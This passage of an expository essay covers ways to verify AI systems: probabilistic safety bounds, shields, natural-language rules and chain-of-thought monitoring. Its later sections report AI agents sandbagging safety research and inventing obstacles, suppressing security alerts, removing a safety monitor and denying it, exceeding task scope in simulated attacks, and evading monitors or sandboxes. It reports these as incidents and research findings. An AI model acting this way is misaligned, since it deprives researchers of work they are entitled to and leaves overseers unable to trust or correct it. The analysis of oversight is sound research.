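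Each of these bounds covers a single prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combined requests with a bank of adversarial instructions, drew 300 prompts at random for each task, and applied ordinary statistics to the verdicts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy task were risky for each of the five models, meaning the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. For insecure code, the figure was at least 27% for every model. For toxicity, it ranged from at least 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models. These results hold for prompts drawn from the same bank, but may not hold for prompts that real attackers write themselves.

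Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for rare harmful answers. They compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers and use the difference to decide which branches look most dangerous. If this guide is poor, the search finds less, but the result is still sound because it adds up only the probabilities of harmful answers the search has found.

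In one test, a small Llama model was asked a dangerous question that it should refuse. Random sampling found no harmful answers, which left any probability from zero to about 5% possible. The search proved that the probability was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so if ten million people asked the question, about four or more would likely get a harmful answer. But the checker was only a short list of forbidden terms, so it counted any answer containing one as harmful, even if the answer was useless. The method gives only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

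*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gets exact answers by simplifying the model. At each step, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%, and combines the rest into a single state where generation stops. A standard model checker, a program that explores every state of a system, can then calculate the exact probability of, for example, a biased text. But if every step keeps 90% of the probability, only about 35% remains after ten tokens. A proof that bias never appears in the simplified process doesn't cover the other 65%, whereas BEAVER counts whatever it hasn't explored as uncertain.

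The bank assistant is a fairly favourable case for such methods, because a command to transfer money is short and a program can easily check whether it matches an approval. A developer could take an email with a forged invoice and prove, for example, that the model has at most a 2% chance of responding with an unapproved transfer. The proof would cover only that exact email. If a thief changed the greeting, the developer would need another proof. If the model reasons for several pages before it issues the command, BEAVER can still bound the chance of an unapproved transfer for any particular text of the reasoning, but that bound doesn't cover the countless other texts the model could have written.

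### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Both kinds of method struggle because they have to check so many cases. Someone who understands how a network works might be able to cover them all at once, as with the sorting routine.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. A computer can try all of the roughly 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but it couldn't try every list of 20. If a researcher can show that the attention layer always gives most of its weight to the largest number, and that the rest of the network copies whichever number gets the most weight, a proof needs to examine only these two mechanisms rather than every list.

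The team wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee. The main obstacle was noise, meaning the many small irregularities in trained weights that don't fit any neat explanation. A short proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction at once, and these worst cases add up from step to step, much as the ranges did in the two-unit example. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later extended the approach to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). Nobody has yet produced such a proof for anything like a chatbot.

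The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, proposes to give up the worst-case assumption. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians already reason this way about Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Around $4 \times 10^{18}$, about one number in 43 is prime. If primes were scattered at random, an even number of that size would be the sum of two primes in about $10^{15}$ ways, so it would be extremely unlikely to have none. This is not a proof, but it is a strong reason to expect that a program searching for an exception will never find one.

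The two-unit network shows how the method would work on a model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and we want to know how often $y$ exceeds 2.5. If we treat the two terms as unrelated, the estimate is one time in 384. But whenever the second term is positive, the two add up to $2x_1$, which can't exceed 2. Including this fact lowers the estimate to zero. A proof must account for every such connection or assume the worst, but a heuristic argument can start with a reasonable estimate and improve it.

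If heuristic arguments worked for large models, they would be the best candidate for verification without proof. Unlike testing, they would use the weights directly, so they could estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any test. But heuristic arguments are unsound by design, so an unnoticed connection can make the estimate badly wrong. This matters especially for safety, because anyone who plants a backdoor is deliberately hiding such a connection.

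The practical results are modest. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. The method that most resembles a heuristic argument fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers. It did better than random sampling but worse than a guided search for inputs that produce the output. Nazeri and colleagues add that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy.

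### Verified code around an unverified network

Engineers who need a guarantee today usually verify a simpler component that controls the network instead of the network itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a shield, a program that checks each action a learned system proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Aerospace engineers use a similar method, runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to take the aircraft or spacecraft outside its safe range.

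The proof is short. Let $S$ be a set of acceptable states, let $T(s,a)$ be all the states that could follow if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $b(s)$ be a backup action. The shield then chooses

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } T(s,a) \subseteq S \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the backup action always leads from a state in $S$ to another state in $S$, a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it. This holds whatever the network proposes, as it does with the payment gate, which is a very simple shield.

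A more ambitious shield could always keep enough in the bank account for the rent. It would block any payment that left too little, and its backup action would be to pay nothing. But the bank might charge a fee overnight, and then even paying nothing would not keep the account in $S$. The designers would have to include every possible fee in $T$ and keep a reserve.

For complicated machines, nobody can write down $S$ by hand, so some researchers train a second, small network to mark the acceptable states, and that network must then be verified too. The 2026 competition included 12 such networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for control tasks with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN proved that six met the conditions and found counterexamples for the other six. Even at this scale, training alone did not reliably produce a valid shield, but verifiers can already detect the faulty ones.

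The proof for a shield covers the system as a whole, not the model inside it. The theorem would hold even if the assistant tried to empty the account every minute. That may be enough for the bank, but a developer who says the model itself is safe by design can't use the shield as evidence, because the proof would be the same for a malicious model. The guarantee also no longer applies when someone runs the model without the shield. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards around it, which Wadhwa and colleagues give as a reason to study the models directly.

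A shield blocks only the actions its designers listed, so one built for payments would not stop an email that commits the account holder to a purchase.

### Why robustness is easier to prove than harmlessness

Most of the image properties in the competition are versions of local robustness. For a particular image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the network has to give the same label to every image $x'$ that is close to it:

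$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

Researchers can specify this property without defining what a cat looks like. They start with a picture that the network already labels correctly and require only that the label doesn't change. The property is useful against an attacker who alters a few pixels, but it is quite weak. A network that labels everything "cat" satisfies it for every picture of a cat. Even a proof for each of a million photos would not cover a new photo that isn't close to any of them.

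Text has no equally natural definition of a small change. "I approve this payment" and "I never approve this payment" differ by one word, and a good assistant must treat them differently. Requiring similar inputs to produce similar outputs everywhere could therefore make a language model worse. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such requirements prevent attention from focusing sharply on the few tokens that matter, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

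Harm is even further from the properties checked in the competition, because it depends on what people do with an answer and nobody has formally specified it. BEAVER avoids the problem by accepting any checker the user supplies, and its guarantee covers only that checker's results. For example, a proof that the bank assistant's messages always score below Detoxify's toxicity threshold would not rule out polite but ruinous advice.

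## Whether natural-language representations give formal assurance

Nobody has a formal definition of an approval or a harm, although most people can describe either in a sentence. Some AI designs therefore use ordinary language. Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed predictor, would hold its beliefs as natural-language statements. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. People can read all of this, which is an advantage over billions of weights. But a proof checker can't interpret ordinary language, so readable sentences aren't enough for a proof.

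### What makes a language formal

A formal language has a fixed grammar, a fixed semantics, and rules of inference that preserve truth. The grammar determines which strings of symbols count as sentences. The semantics is the rule that fixes which states of the world make a sentence true. The rules of inference determine which sentences we may derive from others, and they must never lead from truths to a falsehood. For a set of premises $\Gamma$ and a conclusion $\varphi$,

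$$\Gamma \vdash \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma \models \varphi$$

The left side means we can derive $\varphi$ from the premises using only the shapes of the sentences. The right side means $\varphi$ is true in every state of the world that makes all the premises true. This is why a few hundred lines of code can check a proof about payments without encoding what money is.

In English, looking at shapes isn't enough. One rule of ordinary logic is that if $a$ and $b$ are the same thing, whatever is true of $a$ is true of $b$:

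$$a = b,\; F(a) \;\vdash\; F(b)$$

Suppose the account holder approved the payment to the gas company, but the invoice was forged, so that payment was in fact the payment to a thief. The rule lets us substitute one description for the other and conclude that the account holder approved the payment to a thief. A bank's lawyer might agree, but the account holder certainly wouldn't. English permits both answers because "approved" can apply to the payment itself or to the payment as the customer understood it. A logician would use a different symbol for each meaning, but only after someone had noticed the ambiguity.

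The rule "never transfer money without approval" has a similar problem. Suppose that in January the customer told the assistant to pay the regular bills. In February the assistant also announces that it will buy a £40 birthday present the next day, and the customer doesn't reply.

| What counts as approval | Paying February's electricity bill without asking or giving notice | Buying the present after a day's silence |
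|---|---|---|
| A yes to this particular transfer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A yes to this kind of transfer | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No objection within a day of notice | Forbidden | Allowed |

A cautious designer could choose the strictest reading, but the customer would then have to approve every bill, the chore the assistant was meant to remove. Logic can't reveal which reading the customer wanted, but it forces the designer to choose one, and anyone who reads logic can then see the choice and object to it.

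English words can be part of a formal language. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave fragments of English an exact grammar and semantics. Engineers have since built restricted versions of English, such as Attempto Controlled English, that a program can translate into logic. These versions avoid ambiguity by excluding most of what people ordinarily write. The sentences in current AI designs are not restricted in this way.

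### Beliefs stored as sentences

The mathematics of Scientist AI begins with a set of statements, each of which should describe a definite property of the world. The statement that a particular person prefers red qualifies, but "Red is the best color" doesn't. The system can combine statements using "not" and "and", which have their logical meanings, so if the chance of rain in Montreal is 5%, the chance of no rain must be 95%.

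However, each statement inside these combinations is an unanalysed block of English. Bengio and colleagues write $\omega \models x$ when statement $x$ is true in world $\omega$. This notation requires a rule that determines which worlds make each statement true. Assuming such a rule is normal in a mathematical framework, but a real predictor would have to learn it from data.

Whether it can do so is the subject of a premise that they call adequate natural language semantics. It holds that, with enough data and computing, the predictor won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data justify this. When a sentence is ambiguous, the predictor should spread its probability over the readings. For a harm $H$ and possible readings $r$,

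$$Q(H) = \sum_r Q(r)\,Q(H \mid r)$$

Suppose "approved" has two possible readings. The predictor gives a 70% probability to one under which a payment has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 30% to one under which the chance is 20%. The overall chance of harm is then estimated at about 6%, and a guardrail would probably block the payment. This handles ambiguity sensibly, and in one respect better than a formula, which keeps only the reading its author chose.

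The argument for the premise is that compression and consistency favor the usual meanings of words. The words "the payment was approved" can state a fact, but they also appear in records of what people claimed, such as emails, complaints and court judgments. A single meaning that explains all these records has a shorter description than a separate meaning for each source. A predictor with a deviant meaning would need extra description to specify where it departs from the usual one, and would generally fit the related evidence less well. If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, a deviation that takes 20 bits to describe starts out about a million times less probable.

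This works well against strange, complicated meanings, but less well against a wrong meaning that is simple and nearly always agrees with the right one. "The customer approved the payment" and "the bank's records show that the customer approved the payment" are almost always either both true or both false. If a thief forges an approval and nobody finds out, only the second is true, and no record in the training data shows the difference. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competence with language doesn't guarantee that a factual statement has its intended meaning. Where the anchoring is weak, they want the predictor to express uncertainty or abstain, but it can do that only if it has kept the intended reading as a possibility.

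More basically, logical relations between sentences can't determine what the sentences are about, an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Given any interpretation that makes a set of sentences true, we can swap the objects one for one and adjust what each predicate applies to. The sentences all remain true, but their names now refer to different things. Scientist AI also receives direct measurements and the outputs of programs, which tie a statement such as "the balance at noon was £312" to something outside the text, but no instrument measures consent or harm in the same way.

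Bengio and colleagues propose testing the premise in any real implementation. Paraphrasing a statement or translating it into French should hardly change its probability. Contradictory statements must not both get high probabilities, and if $A$ entails $B$, the predictor must satisfy

$$Q(A) \le Q(B)$$

"The customer approved both payments" can't be more probable than "the customer approved the first payment". Another suggested test uses minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single respect. "The payment was approved" and "the assistant claimed that the payment was approved" should receive different probabilities if the assistant is unreliable. Other tests would involve asking for facts in fields where the training data consist almost entirely of claims.

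Such tests are easy to run, and a failure would be very informative. A pass would be less informative, because a predictor that took "approved" to mean "recorded as approved" could still answer consistently in every language and respect every entailment. A minimal pair would reveal this misreading only if the testers knew of a case in which the record was wrong.

The accuracy claim therefore depends on the premise about language. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as accurate if it approaches the Bayesian posterior, covers the intended readings and is rarely confident without good reason. Their argument takes the coverage of intended readings directly from that premise, which they call an assumption, reserving the word "theorem" for what they prove. They also do not promise convergence to the truth on contested moral questions.

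They add that misunderstandings threaten safety only by combining to favour one particular harm, which they expect to be rare. But a misread word is another single flaw that could cause many mistakes at once, since a predictor that misunderstands "approval" may get every question about approval wrong.

### The case for reasoning in text

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as text. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are easier to align than systems trained to maximise a reward. People can give the agent a goal in ordinary words and read its plans to learn what it intends to do and why.

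*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes a related case for monitoring a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, and calls this a new and fragile opportunity. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations contributed to the paper. Its case depends on training that makes the reasoning useful for reaching the answer, without rewarding the text for looking a certain way.

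There is also a structural reason to expect the text to matter. In a standard transformer with $L$ layers, information passes through at most $L$ layers before the model writes a token. The token then goes back in at the bottom, which allows further steps. If we count each layer as one step, a model that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can complete a chain of $D$ dependent steps only if

$$L(T+1) \ge D$$

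*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that bounds how much serial computation a transformer can do without writing it down. For example, a transformer with 100 layers has to write at least 99 tokens to carry out 10,000 dependent steps. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require visible reasoning.

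The bound is a theorem about reasoning in text, but it covers only how much text there must be. It doesn't ensure that the 99 tokens mean what a reader thinks they mean. A task with fewer dependent steps may need no written reasoning, and an architecture that runs its layers several times before each token can do more reasoning without writing it out.

A developer could prove something stronger by separating the parts of an agent. Suppose one model reads the customer's emails and writes a plan, while another receives only that plan and makes the payments. A proof about the flow of data, like those for seL4, could show that nothing from the emails reaches the payment model except through the plan. An inspector would then know the plan contains everything that passed between the two models. In an ordinary agent, the same network reads, reasons and acts, so information can affect a payment without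 appearing in the text it writes. Even with separate models, the proof wouldn't show that the payment model interprets "settle the usual invoice" as the customer would.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

Reading the text is clearly useful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears:

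$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of innocent behaviour scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent behaviour.

School arithmetic is a good place to look for a gap between a model's written reasoning and its answer, because each step is easy to check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* finds that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. An invalid step in a proof leaves the conclusion unsupported, but a model can write an invalid step and still give the right answer, either because the step didn't matter or because part of the work happened outside the text. The text is therefore a poor guide to how these models reached their answers, even though nobody was monitoring them or pressing them to make their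 reasoning look good.

OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to an OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

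OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, describing one task in each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety label and 16% under the capabilities label. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports how this gap changed when the researchers excluded certain runs.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
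|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated intention to hide reduced help | 4.7 |
| Also no ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Doubts expressed in the reasoning text were a warning sign, because excluding the runs that contained them removed most of the gap. But a reader looking for an explicit decision to hold back would have missed nearly all of it. Treating every doubt as an alarm would produce many false alarms. In OpenAI's records of everyday use, ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on safety research, while Astra explicitly decided to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of tasks. Even if every such decision came with a doubt, only about one in 32 alarms would be correct. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

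### Visible reasoning in the newest models

Earlier in 2026, the outlook for monitoring was better. Researchers asked 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Their success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI called this good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

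GPT-6 Astra has largely undermined this reassurance. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. When OpenAI told the model that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all.

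On December 2, 2026, AISI published results from its tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives several of the figures, which appear below beside OpenAI's.

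| Measure | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student needs | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Follows instructions to change its reasoning text | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted escapes from a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

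The sandbox monitor saw only the models' actions, so this result suggests how well oversight would work if the reasoning text became useless. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Models also still struggled to keep something out of their reasoning when the text ran to tens of thousands of words.

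OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do more without written reasoning as pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The trend is hard to stop because developers use most of these methods to make models more capable, so a guarantee that depends on readable reasoning may weaken with each generation even if nobody intends it.

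OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, its newest flagship evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

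Developers could resist the trend towards reasoning that is harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that preserves information about a model's output in its reasoning, without using feedback from a monitor. This training restored much of what had been lost in models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models without this loss on three safety benchmarks. Developers could also run a smaller model that reasons for longer. Инк reports that such a model can sometimes match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing. However, the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring visible reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now.

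Even if these remedies work, they don't turn visible reasoning into a formal guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a proof that any plan to cause harm appears in the text, in words the reader understands correctly. Nobody has specified this for a general model, let alone proved it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

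### Rules written in English

A written constitution is a set of ordinary-language principles that a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI (2022), a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then uses the principles to choose the better answer from each pair, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

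An important strength of a constitution as a specification is that it can guide a model in situations its writers never imagined. The agent that accepted a commitment for a speaking slot in Davos broke no rule about transfers, but it would probably have broken an instruction to act as a careful employee would. Formal rules tend to fail at the edges of their definitions, where English lets the reader use common sense.

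In Constitutional AI, the principles mean whatever the model and the AI judge take them to mean during training, and nobody can write down that interpretation. After training, the constitution's effect is somewhere in the weights, where an auditor can't read it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, classifies Constitutional AI as both specifying and enforcing rules, and places the Constitutional AI study in its group with a high risk of bias.

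Human law is also written mostly in natural language, and it works well enough for societies to depend on it. But law has courts to settle disputed meanings, usually after something has gone wrong. An AI agent may have to interpret thousands of instructions a day without a judge to consult, and some of its actions may be irreversible.

In October 2026, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off part of a safety system because of how it interpreted an instruction. It had an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agent decided that the instruction also covered automatic security alerts, and suppressed them. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code, then wrongly denied doing so.

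The instruction "Don't send Slack messages" can cover an alert that arrives through Slack. Most employees would know that the writer meant ordinary messages, but the wording allows either reading. OpenAI says that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The company is also testing whether its models look for reasons to justify avoiding oversight. If they do, ambiguous rules are especially risky because the models can use them as justification.

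Clearer wording can help a great deal. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express reports that this behaviour fell substantially when the testers said that anything not on the list of targets was out of scope. Formal systems often have a similar default of treating anything unlisted as out of scope, which leaves less to interpret.

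Astra often identified the limits of its task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. A perfect semantics for English would not have helped in those runs, because even a precise rule needs something to enforce it.

### Translating rules into logic

One approach is to let people write rules in English and have an AI translate them into logic that a verifier can use. Dantas and colleagues identify this translation as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a planning language, were semantically correct. PDDL describes a starting situation and a goal precisely enough for a program to search for a plan.

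The lower figure matches the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Max Zuo and colleagues. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A developer who checked only that the output ran would have accepted nearly all of the mistakes.

These percentages are probably far too low for current models, which can write very long formal proofs. Dantas and colleagues also warn that the evidence for seven of their nine main claims is of very low certainty, with each claim resting on one or two studies in narrow domains. But the benchmark was easy in one respect, because each description had a definite correct translation, whereas "never transfer money without approval" has several defensible ones. A stronger model will make fewer logical mistakes, but it can't determine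 which of those translations is right if the account holder hasn't decided what the rule should mean.

A mistranslation gives false assurance because the proof that follows can be perfectly valid. Let $\varphi$ be the rule people wanted and $\varphi'$ the rule the translator wrote. The verifier proves that the system satisfies $\varphi'$. This guarantees the intended rule only if

$$\varphi' \Rightarrow \varphi$$

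If the translation is too strict, the system is still safe, though it may refuse useful work. If it is too weak, the proof permits what people meant to forbid. Suppose the translator leaves out the condition that the approval must come before the transfer:

$$\text{executed}(x,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s:\ \text{approved}(x,s)$$

If the formula doesn't require approval to come before payment, an assistant could pay on Monday and get approval on Tuesday, and the proof checker would still accept a proof that it obeys the rule. A naming mistake can be worse. If the formula covers "executed" payments but the bank's software labels them "sent", nothing counts as executed, and the formula is true of every assistant, including one that empties the account.

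Even a correct translation may cover too little. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a safety layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The study needs independent replication, but it suggests that a specification should cover what an agent may do over a whole task as well as at each step.

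### Checking a translation

One remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. This would probably catch the missing time condition, since the new sentence would require only that each transfer have an approval at some time. It wouldn't resolve what "approved" means, because the symbol would normally translate back to the same word. If the same model translates in both directions, it may also write the intended rule instead of what the formula states, which would hide the mistake.

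Another remedy is to translate the rule twice and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Suppose each translation is right 34.2% of the time, independently of the other, and that two wrong translations match with probability $w$. When the formulas agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.342^2}{0.342^2 + 0.658^2\,w}$$

Agreement raises the chance that the translation is correct from 34% to 84% if wrong translations match only 5% of the time, but only to about 35% if they match half the time. Two copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, and even two excellent translators may agree on a reading that the customer would reject. Disagreement is often more useful, because the solver can produce a case that one formula allows and the other forbids, and a person can decide which is right.

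Human review also works best with concrete cases. Few account holders can read a formula with quantifiers, but nearly anyone can say whether an assistant should be allowed to pay before asking. A solver can search the formula for surprising permissions, such as using a single approval to pay the rent twice, and present each one as a short story so that the reviewer can judge the rule's consequences without learning logic.

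Review has to be good when there are many rules. If each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are correct is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If reviewers find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures are invented, and real reviewers would probably miss the same subtle cases the translator got wrong. Still, reviewers need to do this only when the rules change, and the proof can then cover every transfer the assistant makes.

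Readable language makes such review possible. A customer can object to a rule before the assistant uses it, and an auditor can compare the rule with what the assistant later did. Visible reasoning can also help investigators. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had altered it. But reading doesn't catch everything. OpenAI's researchers first noticed Astra's poor work on safety research because their projects kept stalling, and one project moved quickly again only after its researcher switched to another model.
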